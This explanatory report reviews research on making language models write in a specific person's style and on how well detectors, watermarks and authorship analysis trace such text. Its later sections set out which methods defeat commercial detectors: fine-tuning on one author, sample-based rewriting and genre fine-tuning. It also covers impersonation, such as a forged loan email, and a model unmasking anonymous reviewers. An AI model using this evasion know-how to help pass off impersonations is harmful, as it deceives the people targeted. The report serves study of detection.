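# Style personalization and the detection of AI-written text: detectors, watermarks and authorship analysis

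## What style personalization is, and three ways to trace AI text

Style personalization means making a language model write like a particular person, called the target author, by giving it samples of that person's writing. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever passage it receives. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models with further training as assistants. Many readers and programs now recognize these assistants' default style, which is part of what makes AI text traceable. Personalization replaces some of that style with the target author's. The method of personalization strongly affects how much is replaced and which kinds of tracing still work afterwards.

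In *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation*, Iofinova, Jovanovic and Alistarh (2025) trained separate copies of a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the emails of two people, Jeff and Kay. The emails came from the archive of Enron, the energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. They then asked both copies for an email telling Drew about a broken phone and asking for a loan. Jeff's copy wrote "Broke my phone. Can you lend me the money" and ended with "Best, Jeff". Jeff's real emails also leave out the subjects of sentences and end with those two words. Kay's copy began by apologizing for the bother and mentioned having "about enough money to buy a beeper".

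Suppose Drew, a colleague of Jeff's, receives the loan request. Drew might want to know whether a machine wrote it (yes), which model wrote it (a Llama model with extra training), and whether Jeff wrote it (no). People often confuse these questions, but other cases have different combinations of answers. If Jeff had asked an email assistant for the same message and pressed send, a machine would have written it but the request would still be Jeff's. People can also impersonate someone without using a machine to write the messages. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) mentions the Danielle Jones and Jenny Nicholl cases, in which the perpetrators sent text messages in their victims' style to mislead investigators.

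*Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs*, a survey by Huang, Chen and Shu (2024), treats these as separate research problems and adds another for text that a person and a model produced together. Whether a machine wrote such mixed text has no clean answer, so *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) considers the source of the ideas and the prose separately. An email that Jeff outlined and an assistant worded has human ideas and AI prose. Definitions of AI prose still differ. The benchmarks in that study count any human text that has passed through a model as AI prose, including one set where the lightest edit changes a median of 2% of the words. Pangram, a commercial detector, labels a text AI-assisted only when the editing passes a threshold.

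### What each way of tracing needs

A detector is a program that classifies a text as human-written or machine-written from the text alone, so Drew could run one on any email from anyone. Some detectors are trained classifiers, and others are statistical tests of how predictable a text is. General-purpose models have recently been used as detectors too. When Desai and colleagues gave such models a single document and a plain question, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of fully AI-generated texts, the same share as Pangram.

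Working out which model wrote a text is harder, and the text alone is usually only enough to identify the company or model family. In the same study, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right lab for nearly every text from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI and for about a third of the texts from eight other labs. It named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, trained a program to choose among five model families. It was right 99.7% of the time on text like its training data, but only 74.3% of the time on unfamiliar kinds of writing by later versions of the same models.

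A watermark gives firmer evidence of which model wrote a text. It is a statistical pattern in word choice, added during generation and readable with a secret key, so a match shows that a machine was involved and points to the system that holds the key. But watermarking applies only where a provider chooses to embed a mark, as Ko and colleagues note. A text without a watermark could therefore come from a person or from a model that never had one. Jeff's loan request came from a model that anyone can download and run at home without a provider's oversight. The request is also very short, and Iofinova and colleagues doubt that such messages carry enough signal for a watermark.

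Stylometry measures writing style to draw conclusions about authorship, such as whether Jeff wrote the email. The features it measures range from word frequencies and punctuation to sentence structure and richness of vocabulary. The most relevant form here is authorship verification, which tests whether a questioned text comes from the author of a set of known texts. It therefore requires emails that Jeff certainly wrote. If the answer is no, the real author could be a machine or another person.

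Recent models still seem to need known writing by the author, though it can presumably come from their training data. Without being given any writing samples or list of candidates, Fable 5.2 named the reviewer behind 55% of some 15,000 anonymous reviews for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference, although nobody had made the reviewers' identities public. Desai and colleagues found that its accuracy was 76% among reviewers whose names it rated most familiar and zero among those whose names it rated completely unfamiliar.

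A few standard measures describe the mistakes that each kind of tracing makes. The false-positive rate is the share of human texts that a detector wrongly flags as AI, and the false-negative rate is the share of AI texts it misses. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) built a classifier from 66 grammatical and rhetorical features that misjudged 9.8% of human texts as AI and 4.2% of AI texts as human. The best current systems wrongly flag far fewer human texts. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one of 9,687 English human texts, a false-positive rate of about 0.01%, and missed roughly 3% of AI texts.

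Both rates depend on the threshold for flagging a text. A stricter threshold flags fewer human writers but misses more AI text. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a random AI text above a random human one, so an AUROC of 0.96 means the AI text gets the higher score in 96 of 100 such pairs. At 0.5 the detector does no better than chance, and below 0.5 it tends to score human text higher. AUROC can also measure how well a program identifies authorship. Gupta and Ishihara obtained 0.96 for a program that compares the style of two Amazon reviews, so two reviews by one person nearly always scored as more similar than two by different people.

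### Why assistants sound like assistants

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After "Can you lend me the", a model might give "money" a probability of 0.6 and "cash" 0.2, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. Because the draw is random, the same request can produce different wording each time. A provider can also add a watermark by slightly biasing the choice among tokens that would all fit.

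The same probabilities can be used to measure existing text. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text, and a lower value means the text is more predictable. To compute it, one takes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token in the text, averages these values, and raises *e* to that average. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) measured short stories this way, using a reader model from a different family than the writer. For stories by a base model, which has learned only to continue text, the average negative log probability was 2.105 per token. After that model had also learned to imitate example answers, the average fell to 1.581. Perplexity therefore fell from about 8.2 to about 4.9, which is like choosing among five equally likely tokens at each step instead of eight. In a second model family, the per-token average fell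 less, by 7 to 9 percent.

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Typically the model first learns to imitate good answers, then learns from human ratings of its own answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that these ratings push the model toward a narrow style because people like familiar text. They tested this on 6,874 pairs in which raters had judged both answers equally correct. Both base models they tried tended to assign a higher probability to the more helpful-looking answer.

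Their mathematics shows what follows. Let α be the weight that raters give to familiarity, and β the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its base version during training. Then, for any given request,

trained probability ∝ (base probability)^γ × exp(true quality / β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

If raters care about familiarity at all, α is above zero and γ is above 1, and an exponent above 1 makes likely answers likelier. Take three replies of equal quality to which the base model gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If α equals β, γ is 2, and squaring and rescaling the probabilities gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The least common reply is now about a fifth as likely as before, though it is as good as the others. The derivation in *Verbalized Sampling* assumes that training reaches its theoretical optimum, which real training only approximates, and other steps in post-training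 also narrow the style. The derivation is still a fairly persuasive account of why assistants from rival companies drift toward similar prose.

The clearest evidence of this drift comes from Reinhart and colleagues, who gave six models about 500 words of a human text and asked for 500 more in the same style, tone and diction. GPT-4o used present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility") at 5.3 times the human rate, turned verbs and adjectives into nouns about twice as often as people do, and used the word "tapestry" in 23% of its outputs. The base versions of Llama 3 stayed much closer to human rates than the assistant versions did. These models are old, and newer ones surely overuse different words, but *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, a later comparison on news text, also found less variety of syntax and vocabulary in newer instruction-tuned models than in older models without such tuning.

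*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on text from base models and their post-trained versions, which continued the same human-written openings at matched lengths. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 98.5% of the continuations by post-trained models but only 9.2% of those by base models. For GPTZero, another commercial detector, the figures were 84.5% and 2.9%. The test included small open models such as Llama-3.1-8B, so the exact gap may not carry over to the largest systems. Still, it suggests that a good detector responds mostly to the assistant style of post-trained models, and much less to the fact that a machine chose the words. If so, the more of that style a personalization method removes, the harder the text will be to detect.

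The default style varies between models. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that much of the measured sameness between models comes from comparing answers to the same prompt, though some of it remains in a fairer comparison. The labs' styles also remain distinguishable. In the explanations that Desai and colleagues collected, GPT's writing relies on hedging and aphorisms, Claude's stories end quietly, and Gemini's prose uses many adjectives.

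### Three methods of personalization

The easiest method is prompted imitation, which places writing samples in the model's prompt and asks for new text in the same style. In a common variant, software searches a person's archive for relevant messages and inserts them automatically. Because the model computes each probability from all the text so far, the samples shift those probabilities, but only while they remain in the prompt. The weights, the learned numbers that produced the default style, do not change, so some of that style should remain. Gupta and Ishihara found that it did when six recent models imitated 100 Amazon reviewers, using about 2,100 words of samples each time. A classifier choosing among the six models and "human" identified the right source about 87% of the time, compared with one in seven for random guessing.

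Style-transfer rewriting uses a program to reword a finished text in a target author's style while keeping its meaning. The original may come from a person or a model, which already makes it hard to say who wrote the result. The program is often a language model, either prompted or specially trained, as in other personalization methods, but here it starts from a finished text. Humanizers also reword finished text, but they are meant to make AI text look human in general, not to match a particular author.

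Author-specific fine-tuning changes a model's weights by continuing its training on one person's writing. The person's habits are then stored in the same weights that held the assistant's manner. The Enron emails were produced this way. The method used to require expertise and expensive machines, but Iofinova and colleagues argue that it no longer does. They cite work in which training on about 75 emails, for a few hours on a graphics card costing about $1,200, brought a model's word overlap with the person's real messages close to what hundreds of emails achieved. More than half of the resulting emails passed as genuine with human judges who had been primed to be suspicious. The same work found that fine-tuning worked clearly better than putting samples in the prompt, even when the prompted model was the stronger of the two.

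Some people can be imitated without anyone collecting samples of their writing. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 only a Reddit username and the name of a forum, and asked for two comments in that user's style. For 166 accounts, the model had rated the username as familiar and had also recognized the user's real comments. It attributed at least one of the imitations to the target user for 45% of these accounts, and for none of the 149 accounts that it neither knew nor recognized. Because the same model wrote and judged the imitations, the result shows less about whether the user's friends would believe them.

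Most personalization is probably innocent, since the big email services now market it as a convenience. According to Google's *Improvements To Help Me Write in Gmail* (May 2026), the drafting feature can match the tone and style of the user's earlier emails on business and enterprise plans, paid consumer plans and an education add-on. Google's current help page adds that this happens without explicit instructions, and that users can list the emails and documents behind a draft. That looks more like prompted imitation than a separately trained model for every customer. An earlier Google announcement, *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, offered everyone a free basic drafting tool and free suggested replies meant to match how the user writes. According to Microsoft's *Ask Copilot to make email drafts sound like you*, Outlook users describe their own habits in a settings box, such as bulleted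 lists or an informal tone. Copilot then works from a description and no samples, which puts it just outside style personalization in the strict sense.

So Jeff could legitimately send Drew an email that a machine wrote in Jeff's style. A detector might correctly flag both that email and the forged loan request as AI-written, but Drew still wouldn't know which one Jeff had asked the machine to write.

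## Detectors against text imitated from a few samples

A detector can flag an imitation of someone's style only if the text keeps some patterns typical of the model's own writing. Prompted imitation usually keeps them, since it doesn't change the model's weights. In the best-controlled test so far, three commercial detectors caught 82% to 90% of imitations that models had written from five samples each. Another study got nearly the opposite result with a different detector, whose median score fell from 100% AI to 0%. What detectors measure helps explain the difference.

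### Detectors that measure predictability

Likelihood-based detectors use a language model to measure how predictable a text is. The simplest ones compute the text's perplexity and flag anything below a threshold, because models tend to use likely words more than people do. But the detector has no access to the prompt, which can make otherwise unlikely words likely. The standard example, from *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024), is a request for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Any answer will put those two words close together. A model that scores the answer without the request gives that combination a very low probability, so the perplexity is high even though the text is machine-written.

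The same paper introduced a detector called Binoculars, which corrects for this with a second model:

score = log-perplexity / log cross-perplexity

The top of the fraction measures how surprising the actual tokens are. The bottom measures how surprising one model's next-token predictions are, on average, to the other model. A strange subject tends to raise both numbers. Suppose a routine email has 2.0 on top and 2.5 below, while the capybara text has 3.2 and 4.0. Both score 0.8, so a threshold of 0.9 would flag both as AI-written. People more often choose words that are unexpected even for the context, so human text tends to score higher.

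Fast-DetectGPT, another well-known method, compares the words in a text with words that could have stood in their place. *Glimpse* (2024), which extends the method, uses the example of a text that begins with "President". A model might give "Joe" a probability of 0.37 as the next token, "Biden" 0.24 and "Donald" 0.11. The detector computes

curvature = (log *p* − μ) / σ,

where *p* is the probability of the actual text, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log probability when the software draws other tokens at each position. A text that takes the "Joe" option again and again ends up well above the average of its alternatives. According to *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023), the result is typically around 3 for machine text and close to 0 for human text.

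Writing samples are part of the prompt, so they can cause a version of the capybara problem. For a model with Jeff's emails in its prompt, "Broke my phone" is a likely opening. The detector's model, without those emails, would give "I broke my phone" a higher probability. Binoculars probably corrects less well for a strange style than for a strange subject. Leaving out the "I" raises the perplexity, but the cross-perplexity depends on what the two models predict at that point, and both still predict "I".

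Some imitations match their target's perplexity much more closely than others. In *Decoding AI Authorship* (2026), Walt Whitman's poems had a median perplexity of 82. Claude Sonnet 3.5's imitations had a median of 83, statistically indistinguishable from the originals, while GPT-4o's had a median of 59. Donald Trump's own texts had a median of 65, but Claude's imitations of him had a median of 32. It is also less safe than it was to assume that AI text is more predictable than human text, since *Detecting the Machine* (2026) found that the difference in perplexity can be reversed with modern models.

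Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Tricks Detectors*, tested likelihood-based detectors on prompted imitation. They had four models continue each of 1,000 blog posts from its first 30 tokens, with one to three other posts by the same blogger in the prompt. Fast-DetectGPT reached an AUROC of 0.99 on text by Qwen2.5-72B, 0.85 on Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.58 on GPT-4o. A detector that used only average log probability scored 0.42 on GPT-4o, somewhat worse than guessing.

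Gao and colleagues attribute the poor results to personalization because most of these detectors did better on a general benchmark. But that benchmark uses older models and other kinds of writing, such as Wikipedia articles and research abstracts. Fast-DetectGPT scored only 0.55 on text from one of the older models, BLOOMz, even without imitation. Without results for blog posts that the same four models wrote without samples, we can't tell how much of the drop comes from imitation.

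### Detectors that learn from examples

A trained classifier learns from many texts of known origin, so its developers don't have to specify which features matter. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, describe how they built the first version of Pangram. They began with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier. For a sample of these, they had language models write "synthetic mirrors", texts on the same topic and of the same length. Without mirrors, the classifier might have learned to identify AI texts by length or topic. Some mirrors started from an excerpt of the human document, which pulled the model's style toward the original's. Pangram's training has therefore included a mild form of prompted imitation from early on.

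Adding more random examples stopped helping at about 40,000 per kind of writing, because most of them were too easy. Emi and Spero then ran the partly trained classifier over their whole pool of human documents and selected texts it wrongly flagged as AI-written. They made an AI-written mirror of each, added both versions to the training data, retrained the classifier, and repeated these steps until it stopped improving. This method, called hard negative mining, cut the false-positive rate on human texts outside the training set from 2.29% to 0.02%, and on Wikipedia articles from 5.34% to 0.05%. Pangram now builds its detector by fine-tuning a language model, and says it uses no perplexity measure.

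A model that imitates samples may escape a classifier like this because the samples' style replaces the stock phrases and sentence rhythms the classifier has learned to associate with assistants. The model may also copy whole phrases from the samples, so that part of its output is human writing.

Trained classifiers can also fail on text from models newer than their training data, even when no imitation is involved. In March 2026, shortly after the release of GPT-5.4, Pangram 3.2 labelled 66% of that model's research abstracts as fully human, although nobody had tried to disguise them. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) reports that accuracy rose substantially after Pangram's update in May. A test of detectors on imitated text therefore needs ordinary text from the same models as a control.

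### Epoch AI's test of three detectors

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, included such a control. Its human texts are 495 passages of roughly 500 words by 99 well-known writers, split equally among blogging, fiction and scientific writing. All were written before 2022, and so before ChatGPT. For each author, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each received five passages and wrote a new piece in the same style on a subject the model chose. Each model then got a plain request for a text on the same subject, such as a short story about a lost dog. The result was 297 imitations and 297 ordinary AI texts on matching subjects. Epoch AI removed titles and headings and shortened overlong pieces so that detectors couldn't rely on format.

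The detectors were Pangram 3.3.2, GPTZero and Originality.ai, in the versions available in June 2026. All three are trained classifiers, so the results may not carry over to likelihood-based methods. In *GPTZero*, the company's own account of its detector, Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe a neural network trained on labelled examples. Epoch AI instead describes GPTZero as relying on perplexity and on how much it varies across a text, which was true of the original version.

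| Detector in Epoch AI's test | Human text flagged | Plain AI text missed | Imitations missed | Blog imitations missed | Fiction imitations missed | Scientific imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 4% | 1% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 0.7% | 11% | 6% | 2% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0.3% | 18% | 19% | 5% | 29% |

The plain texts and the imitations cover the same subjects and come from the same models, so the samples and the instruction to copy their style almost certainly caused the rise in misses. The rise is large in relative terms, but most imitations were still detected. Originality.ai also flagged 19 human passages, 16 of them fiction.

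All three detectors had the most trouble with scientific writing, which accounts for most of the misses. Outside science, Pangram missed 5 of 198 imitations and GPTZero missed 8. Of Pangram's 30 misses, 16 were among the 33 scientific passages written by Gemini. The rates for groups like this one are rough because each has only 33 passages.

A plausible explanation for the science result is that a short request produces something like a popular explainer, while five real passages give the model examples of how a research paper sounds. Research prose is also fairly uniform, so a model's usual patterns may stand out less. The subject matter can't be the reason, because the detectors caught nearly all the plain texts on the same subjects.

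If that is right, samples from another scientist might work just as well. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) offers some indirect support. In that study, models rewrote human abstracts with no instruction to imitate anyone, and Pangram 3.3.2 labelled from 26.5% (social sciences) to 45.2% (health sciences) of the results as fully human, depending on the field. Those models also had real scientific prose in their prompts. Epoch AI didn't try samples by a different author in the same genre, so its test shows that samples help AI text pass as human, but not that the target author's personal style is the reason.

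The miss rates also depend on how "Mixed" verdicts are counted, which Pangram and GPTZero can return for text that is partly human and partly AI. None of the imitations fit that description, so Epoch AI counted "Mixed" as a miss. Counting it as a detection lowers Pangram's miss rate from 10.1% to 6.1% and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%. An editor who only wants to know which submissions to check more closely would probably prefer the lower figures, while a university that needs a clear verdict against a student would have more reason to use the higher ones.

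Epoch AI notes that it tried only one method of evasion, used each detector's default verdict, and tested only passages of about 500 words. Jeff's loan request is far shorter. The writers were also well known, so some of their work was probably in the models' training data. This may have made the imitations better than they would be with five samples from an unknown writer.

Pangram has since released Pangram 4 and planned to keep the previous generation available only until September 30, 2026, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*. In Pangram's own benchmarks, the new version catches 99.66% of AI text. However, it has trouble with scientific writing. *SnapJudge* (2026) found that it flagged at most a quarter of math-heavy passages by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It is unclear how well Pangram 4 would detect Epoch AI's imitations.

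### Rewriting answers with an author's sample

*Who Can You Hide Behind?* (Ameen, Rafat and Islam, 2026) tested a form of style-transfer rewriting that also relies on a sample in the prompt. Gemini rewrote 991 AI-written answers to everyday questions, such as how to budget or cook, using an excerpt by one of 55 named authors for each. The AI detector from QuillBot, a company that sells writing tools, scored each answer before and after rewriting. The median score fell from 100% to 0% and the mean from 67.9% to 11.2%. Two-thirds of the rewrites scored exactly 0%.

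Of the originals, 292 already scored below 50%, so the other 699 are a fairer test. Their mean score fell from 95.1% to 12.0% after rewriting, and only 67 stayed at 50% or above. The fall is real and very large, but its cause is much less certain.

Ameen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test having Gemini rewrite the same answers without imitating an author. Without that comparison, a lower detector score can't be attributed to the authors' styles, because rewording alone can lower it. A change of model might also matter. The study materials don't document where the original answers came from. If another model wrote them, the scores may differ because QuillBot is worse at detecting Gemini's text.

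Copied phrases explain at most part of the pattern. Ameen and colleagues measured what share of each rewrite's five-word sequences also appeared in the author's excerpt. Rewrites with more than 20% overlap had a mean score of 1.5%, so copying is associated with lower scores. But 663 of the 991 rewrites had less than 5% overlap, and their mean score was only 15.2%. Most of the fall in scores must therefore have another cause, unless the rewrites often paraphrased the excerpts closely, which this measure would miss.

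The rewrites were also much longer than the originals, with a median of 428 words against 92. Among the rewrites, length had no relation to the score. This is only weak evidence that the added length didn't affect the scores, because it compares long texts with other long texts. The study included no ordinary AI answers of 400 words. Many rewrites also turned a short answer into an essay, and nobody checked whether they kept its meaning. A rewrite that no longer gives the original answer is of little use to someone who wants to pass that answer off as their own.

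Results varied widely by author. For ten authors, including the essayist Jia Tolentino and the novelist Haruki Murakami, every rewrite scored 0%. For six others, including the physicist Brian Greene and the journalist Fareed Zakaria, the mean score stayed above 50%. Ameen and colleagues suggest that QuillBot may treat measured explanatory prose as AI-like whoever wrote it. They could have tested this by scoring excerpts from the imitated writers' own work, but did not. The comparison between authors is also weakened because Gemini rewrote different answers for different authors, and its instructions changed during the study.

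The kind of prose that best evades detection seems to depend on the detector. Epoch AI's detectors caught nearly all the imitated fiction and had the most trouble with science, whereas QuillBot passed every Murakami rewrite as human and kept flagging the Greene rewrites. The texts aren't strictly comparable, since Greene's popular science is very different from a research paper.

### What a few samples achieve

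At a cut-off score of 50%, QuillBot missed 29% of the AI answers before rewriting and 92% afterwards. Epoch AI's three detectors missed at most 0.7% of plain AI texts and 10% to 18% of the imitations. QuillBot was evidently the weaker detector even before the rewriting, although the short originals gave it less text to assess. Detectors differ this much in other tests too. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Pangram's miss rate stayed low on text from a humanizer, while GPTZero missed around half or more in most genres.

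The tasks also differed: one study used new pieces on freely chosen subjects, and the other used rewrites of existing answers. Running Pangram on the rewrites, or QuillBot on Epoch AI's imitations, would show how much of the gap comes from the detectors. I suspect most of it does, but no one has published that comparison.

Other evidence also suggests that good detectors can still identify text written from style instructions or samples. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) found that imitations of everyday writers based on five samples remained easy to detect. For a 2025 competition, described in *Overview of the "Voight-Kampff" Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025), models wrote essays and pastiches of novels from descriptions of an author's style. The best of 24 detectors achieved a mean score of 0.99. The entrants had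 training data of the same kind, which makes the task easier than Epoch AI's, but it also means that developers can respond to imitation by training their detectors on it.

Including a few samples in a prompt gives AI text a modest chance of passing a strong detector, a better chance if it is scientific prose, and possibly a very good chance of passing a weak detector, but it doesn't make the text reliably pass as human. Author-specific fine-tuning may do more. In the half of Gao and colleagues' benchmark that used it, the likelihood-based detectors did worse than guessing on average.

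## Detectors against models fine-tuned on one author

Fine-tuning a model on one author's books can remove the assistant style that mostly remains when a model is only prompted to imitate the author. In the most direct test, Pangram flagged 97% of literary imitations by models given writing samples in a prompt, but only 3% of those by models fine-tuned on the target author's books. The test included just 30 texts from fine-tuned models, and Pangram has since released new versions.

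### Why further training removes the assistant style

Fine-tuning on an author's prose repeats the exercise by which the model first learned language. At each position in a passage, the software adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that the author actually wrote. Training tries to minimize

loss = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(token | earlier tokens),

where *N* is the number of tokens. This is the same average that perplexity is based on. Nobody rates the model's answers during this training, so it gets no reward for sounding familiar or helpful.

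In the earlier example, post-training sharpened the probabilities of three replies from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Suppose the target author chooses among three phrasings 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. The sharpened model then has an average loss of about 1.02, while a model that matched the author's frequencies would have the lowest possible loss, 0.90. Training therefore pushes the model to use the rare phrasing more often, which reverses the sharpening.

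Putting writing samples in a prompt doesn't change the model's sharpened weights. Fine-tuning does change them, but it probably doesn't remove every assistant habit, because in practice training stops short of the optimum and a set of novels contains little that is relevant to tasks such as answering customer complaints.

If this account is right, detectors should score text from a fine-tuned model much as they score text from a base model. Pangram rarely flagged base-model text in the test by Anand and colleagues.

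### Imitations of literary authors

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI and human imitations of 50 acclaimed authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. Twenty-eight writers from leading American graduate programs in creative writing produced the human imitations, and three assistants (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) produced the AI ones. For each author, the writers and assistants received the same 20 excerpts, description of the style and summary of what the new passage should contain. They produced 150 human and 150 AI excerpts of up to 450 words.

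The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The training data paired short passages from the books with descriptions of their content, so each copy learned to turn a description into a passage in its author's style. Each copy then wrote one excerpt.

Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted texts and GPTZero flagged 91%. Of the 30 fine-tuned texts, Pangram flagged one (3%) and GPTZero flagged none. Neither detector flagged any of the human imitations at the threshold the researchers chose. With only 30 texts, Pangram's true detection rate for fine-tuned texts could plausibly be as high as 17%, still far below its 97% for prompted texts.

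The choice of model can't explain the gap. Pangram missed only four or five of the 150 prompted texts, so it must have caught at least 45 of the 50 that GPT-4o wrote. Copying probably doesn't explain it either, because the researchers checked the fine-tuned outputs for verbatim passages from the books and replaced the few they found. They also had ordinary GPT-4o correct grammar and awkward phrasing in these outputs. If this had any effect, it probably made the texts slightly easier to detect.

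Training a model and generating 100,000 words, about the length of a novel, cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81. The human writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length, though the AI figure leaves out the editing needed to turn raw excerpts into a book. Imitations weren't noticeably better for authors with more training text. But even the novelist Tony Tulathimutte, with only two books in the training data, had far more text than most people's email archives would provide.

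Fine-tuning also changed what readers thought of the texts. The 28 writers served as expert judges of each other's work, and 516 college-educated general readers judged the same pairs of human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. The table gives the odds ratio for choosing the AI text, where a value above 1 means readers favored it.

| Readers and question | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
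|---|---|---|
| Experts: closer to the author's style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| Experts: better written | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 1.06 | 16.65 |
| General readers: better written | 1.82 | 5.42 |

An odds ratio of 8.16 corresponds to choosing the AI text in about 74% of pairs. Only the experts reversed their preference, since general readers had already preferred the prompted AI's writing and had no clear preference on style. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), the experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of comparisons with prompted AI, but the AI text in 62% of comparisons after fine-tuning. In both papers, the human texts were written by other people imitating the author, so the results don't show that readers would mistake the AI text for the author's own work.

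Among prompted texts, experts were less likely to choose those with higher Pangram scores, and clichés seem to be part of the reason. Chakrabarty and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.1 to list possible clichés in each excerpt, then counted only those that two of the researchers had independently confirmed. Clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link between Pangram's score and the experts' choices before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning they accounted for 1.3%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

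The paper's abstract attributes the reversal in the experts' preference to fine-tuning's removal of AI quirks such as clichés. This is plausible, but the cliché analysis is fairly weak evidence for it. Most of the original link came from something other than clichés. After fine-tuning, Pangram classified nearly all the texts as human, so its verdicts varied much less and left less for clichés to explain. The experts' written comments are more persuasive. They praised the distinctive voice of the fine-tuned Tulathimutte imitation, whose vocabulary had become much cruder than an assistant's, and the Spanish slang and humor in the imitation of Junot Díaz. The researchers write that fine-tuning helped to remove ChatGPT's "officious disembodied robovoice".

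### Newer versions of the detectors

No one appears to have published a test of a 2026 detector on text from models fine-tuned on individual authors. Epoch AI tested 2026 versions, but only on imitations produced by prompting. Desai and colleagues tested the recent Pangram 4.1, but on AI text in general, so their results may be weak evidence about fine-tuned models.

Pangram attributes part of its success with new models to the fact that a new release tends to keep much of its predecessors' style, so its text resembles text the detector was trained on. Fine-tuning on one author weakens that resemblance. When Pangram misses text from a public model, as it once did with GPT-5.4, it can fix the problem by collecting text from that model, but the owner of a private model trained on Jeff's emails has no reason to give Pangram any examples.

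The closest evidence on newer versions of Pangram comes from base models. *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* (Dhingra and Pruthi, 2026) reports that text from these models still generally passes Pangram 4 and falls outside what Pangram says it is built to detect. Fine-tuning on human prose moves a model's writing back toward that of a base model, so Pangram 4 would probably still miss many author-specific imitations. It might do better if its developers have trained it on such imitations.

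### Fine-tuning on a genre

A model can lose its assistant style without imitating a particular person. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) fine-tuned four models on 800 or 2,000 tweets about random topics. The tweets came from many people, so the models learned a genre rather than an individual's style. Training cost at most $26 per model.

The researchers then took 11,000 human tweets on 11 controversial topics, including abortion and Brexit, all written before March 2022. GPT-4o summarized each tweet's topic and stance, and the models wrote a new tweet from that summary, so the human and AI tweets expressed similar opinions on the same subjects. The table gives the accuracy of several detectors on an equal mix of human and AI tweets, where guessing would score 50%. It also gives the accuracy of human readers in a separate experiment.

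| Who or what judged the tweets | Ordinary GPT-4o | GPT-4o fine-tuned on 2,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on text from the same model | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Binoculars, with its standard threshold | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Human readers | 61.2% | 53.9% |

Binoculars had the best result of any off-the-shelf detector on any of the fine-tuned models, 61% on a version of Llama-3-8B. But it was already poor at detecting ordinary GPT-4o tweets, so the length and informality of tweets probably explain its failure at least as much as fine-tuning does. GPTZero's results are more informative about the effect of fine-tuning, because it was very accurate before the models were fine-tuned.

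The ordinary tweets were easy to detect partly because they were longer than human tweets and contained far more emojis. Fine-tuning nearly eliminated these differences, along with most of the differences in grammar, such as the overuse of contractions and adverbs. Shorter text is generally harder to classify, which may have contributed to GPTZero's fall.

Dawkins and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a human tweet and asked for ten variations, and the specially trained classifier still identified the source 86.7% of the time. Including a human example in the prompt made detection harder, but fine-tuning had a much larger effect. Because the fine-tuned models were trained on many people's writing, evading a detector seems to depend more on losing the assistant's usual style than on acquiring a particular person's. A direct test would run the same detectors on text from models trained on one author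 and from models trained on many authors in the same genre.

### Reversed scores in StyloBench

In some tests, detectors score fine-tuned imitations as more human than the real author's work. Gao and colleagues found this with StyloBench, a benchmark they presented at the language technology conference ACL 2026. Its literary subset uses fine-tuning, rather than the prompting used in the blog subset described earlier, to imitate seven authors: Jane Austen, Charles Dickens, Fyodor Dostoyevsky, Plato, Bernard Shaw, Jonathan Swift and Mark Twain.

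For each author, the researchers took 1,000 passages from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly old books, as the human texts. They trained three small models on up to 3,000 other passages by the same author. Each model then continued the first 30 tokens of every human passage. The literary subset tests whether detectors can recognize a model imitating an author, but not what happens when fine-tuning removes an assistant's habits, because these were base models with little or no assistant style to lose.

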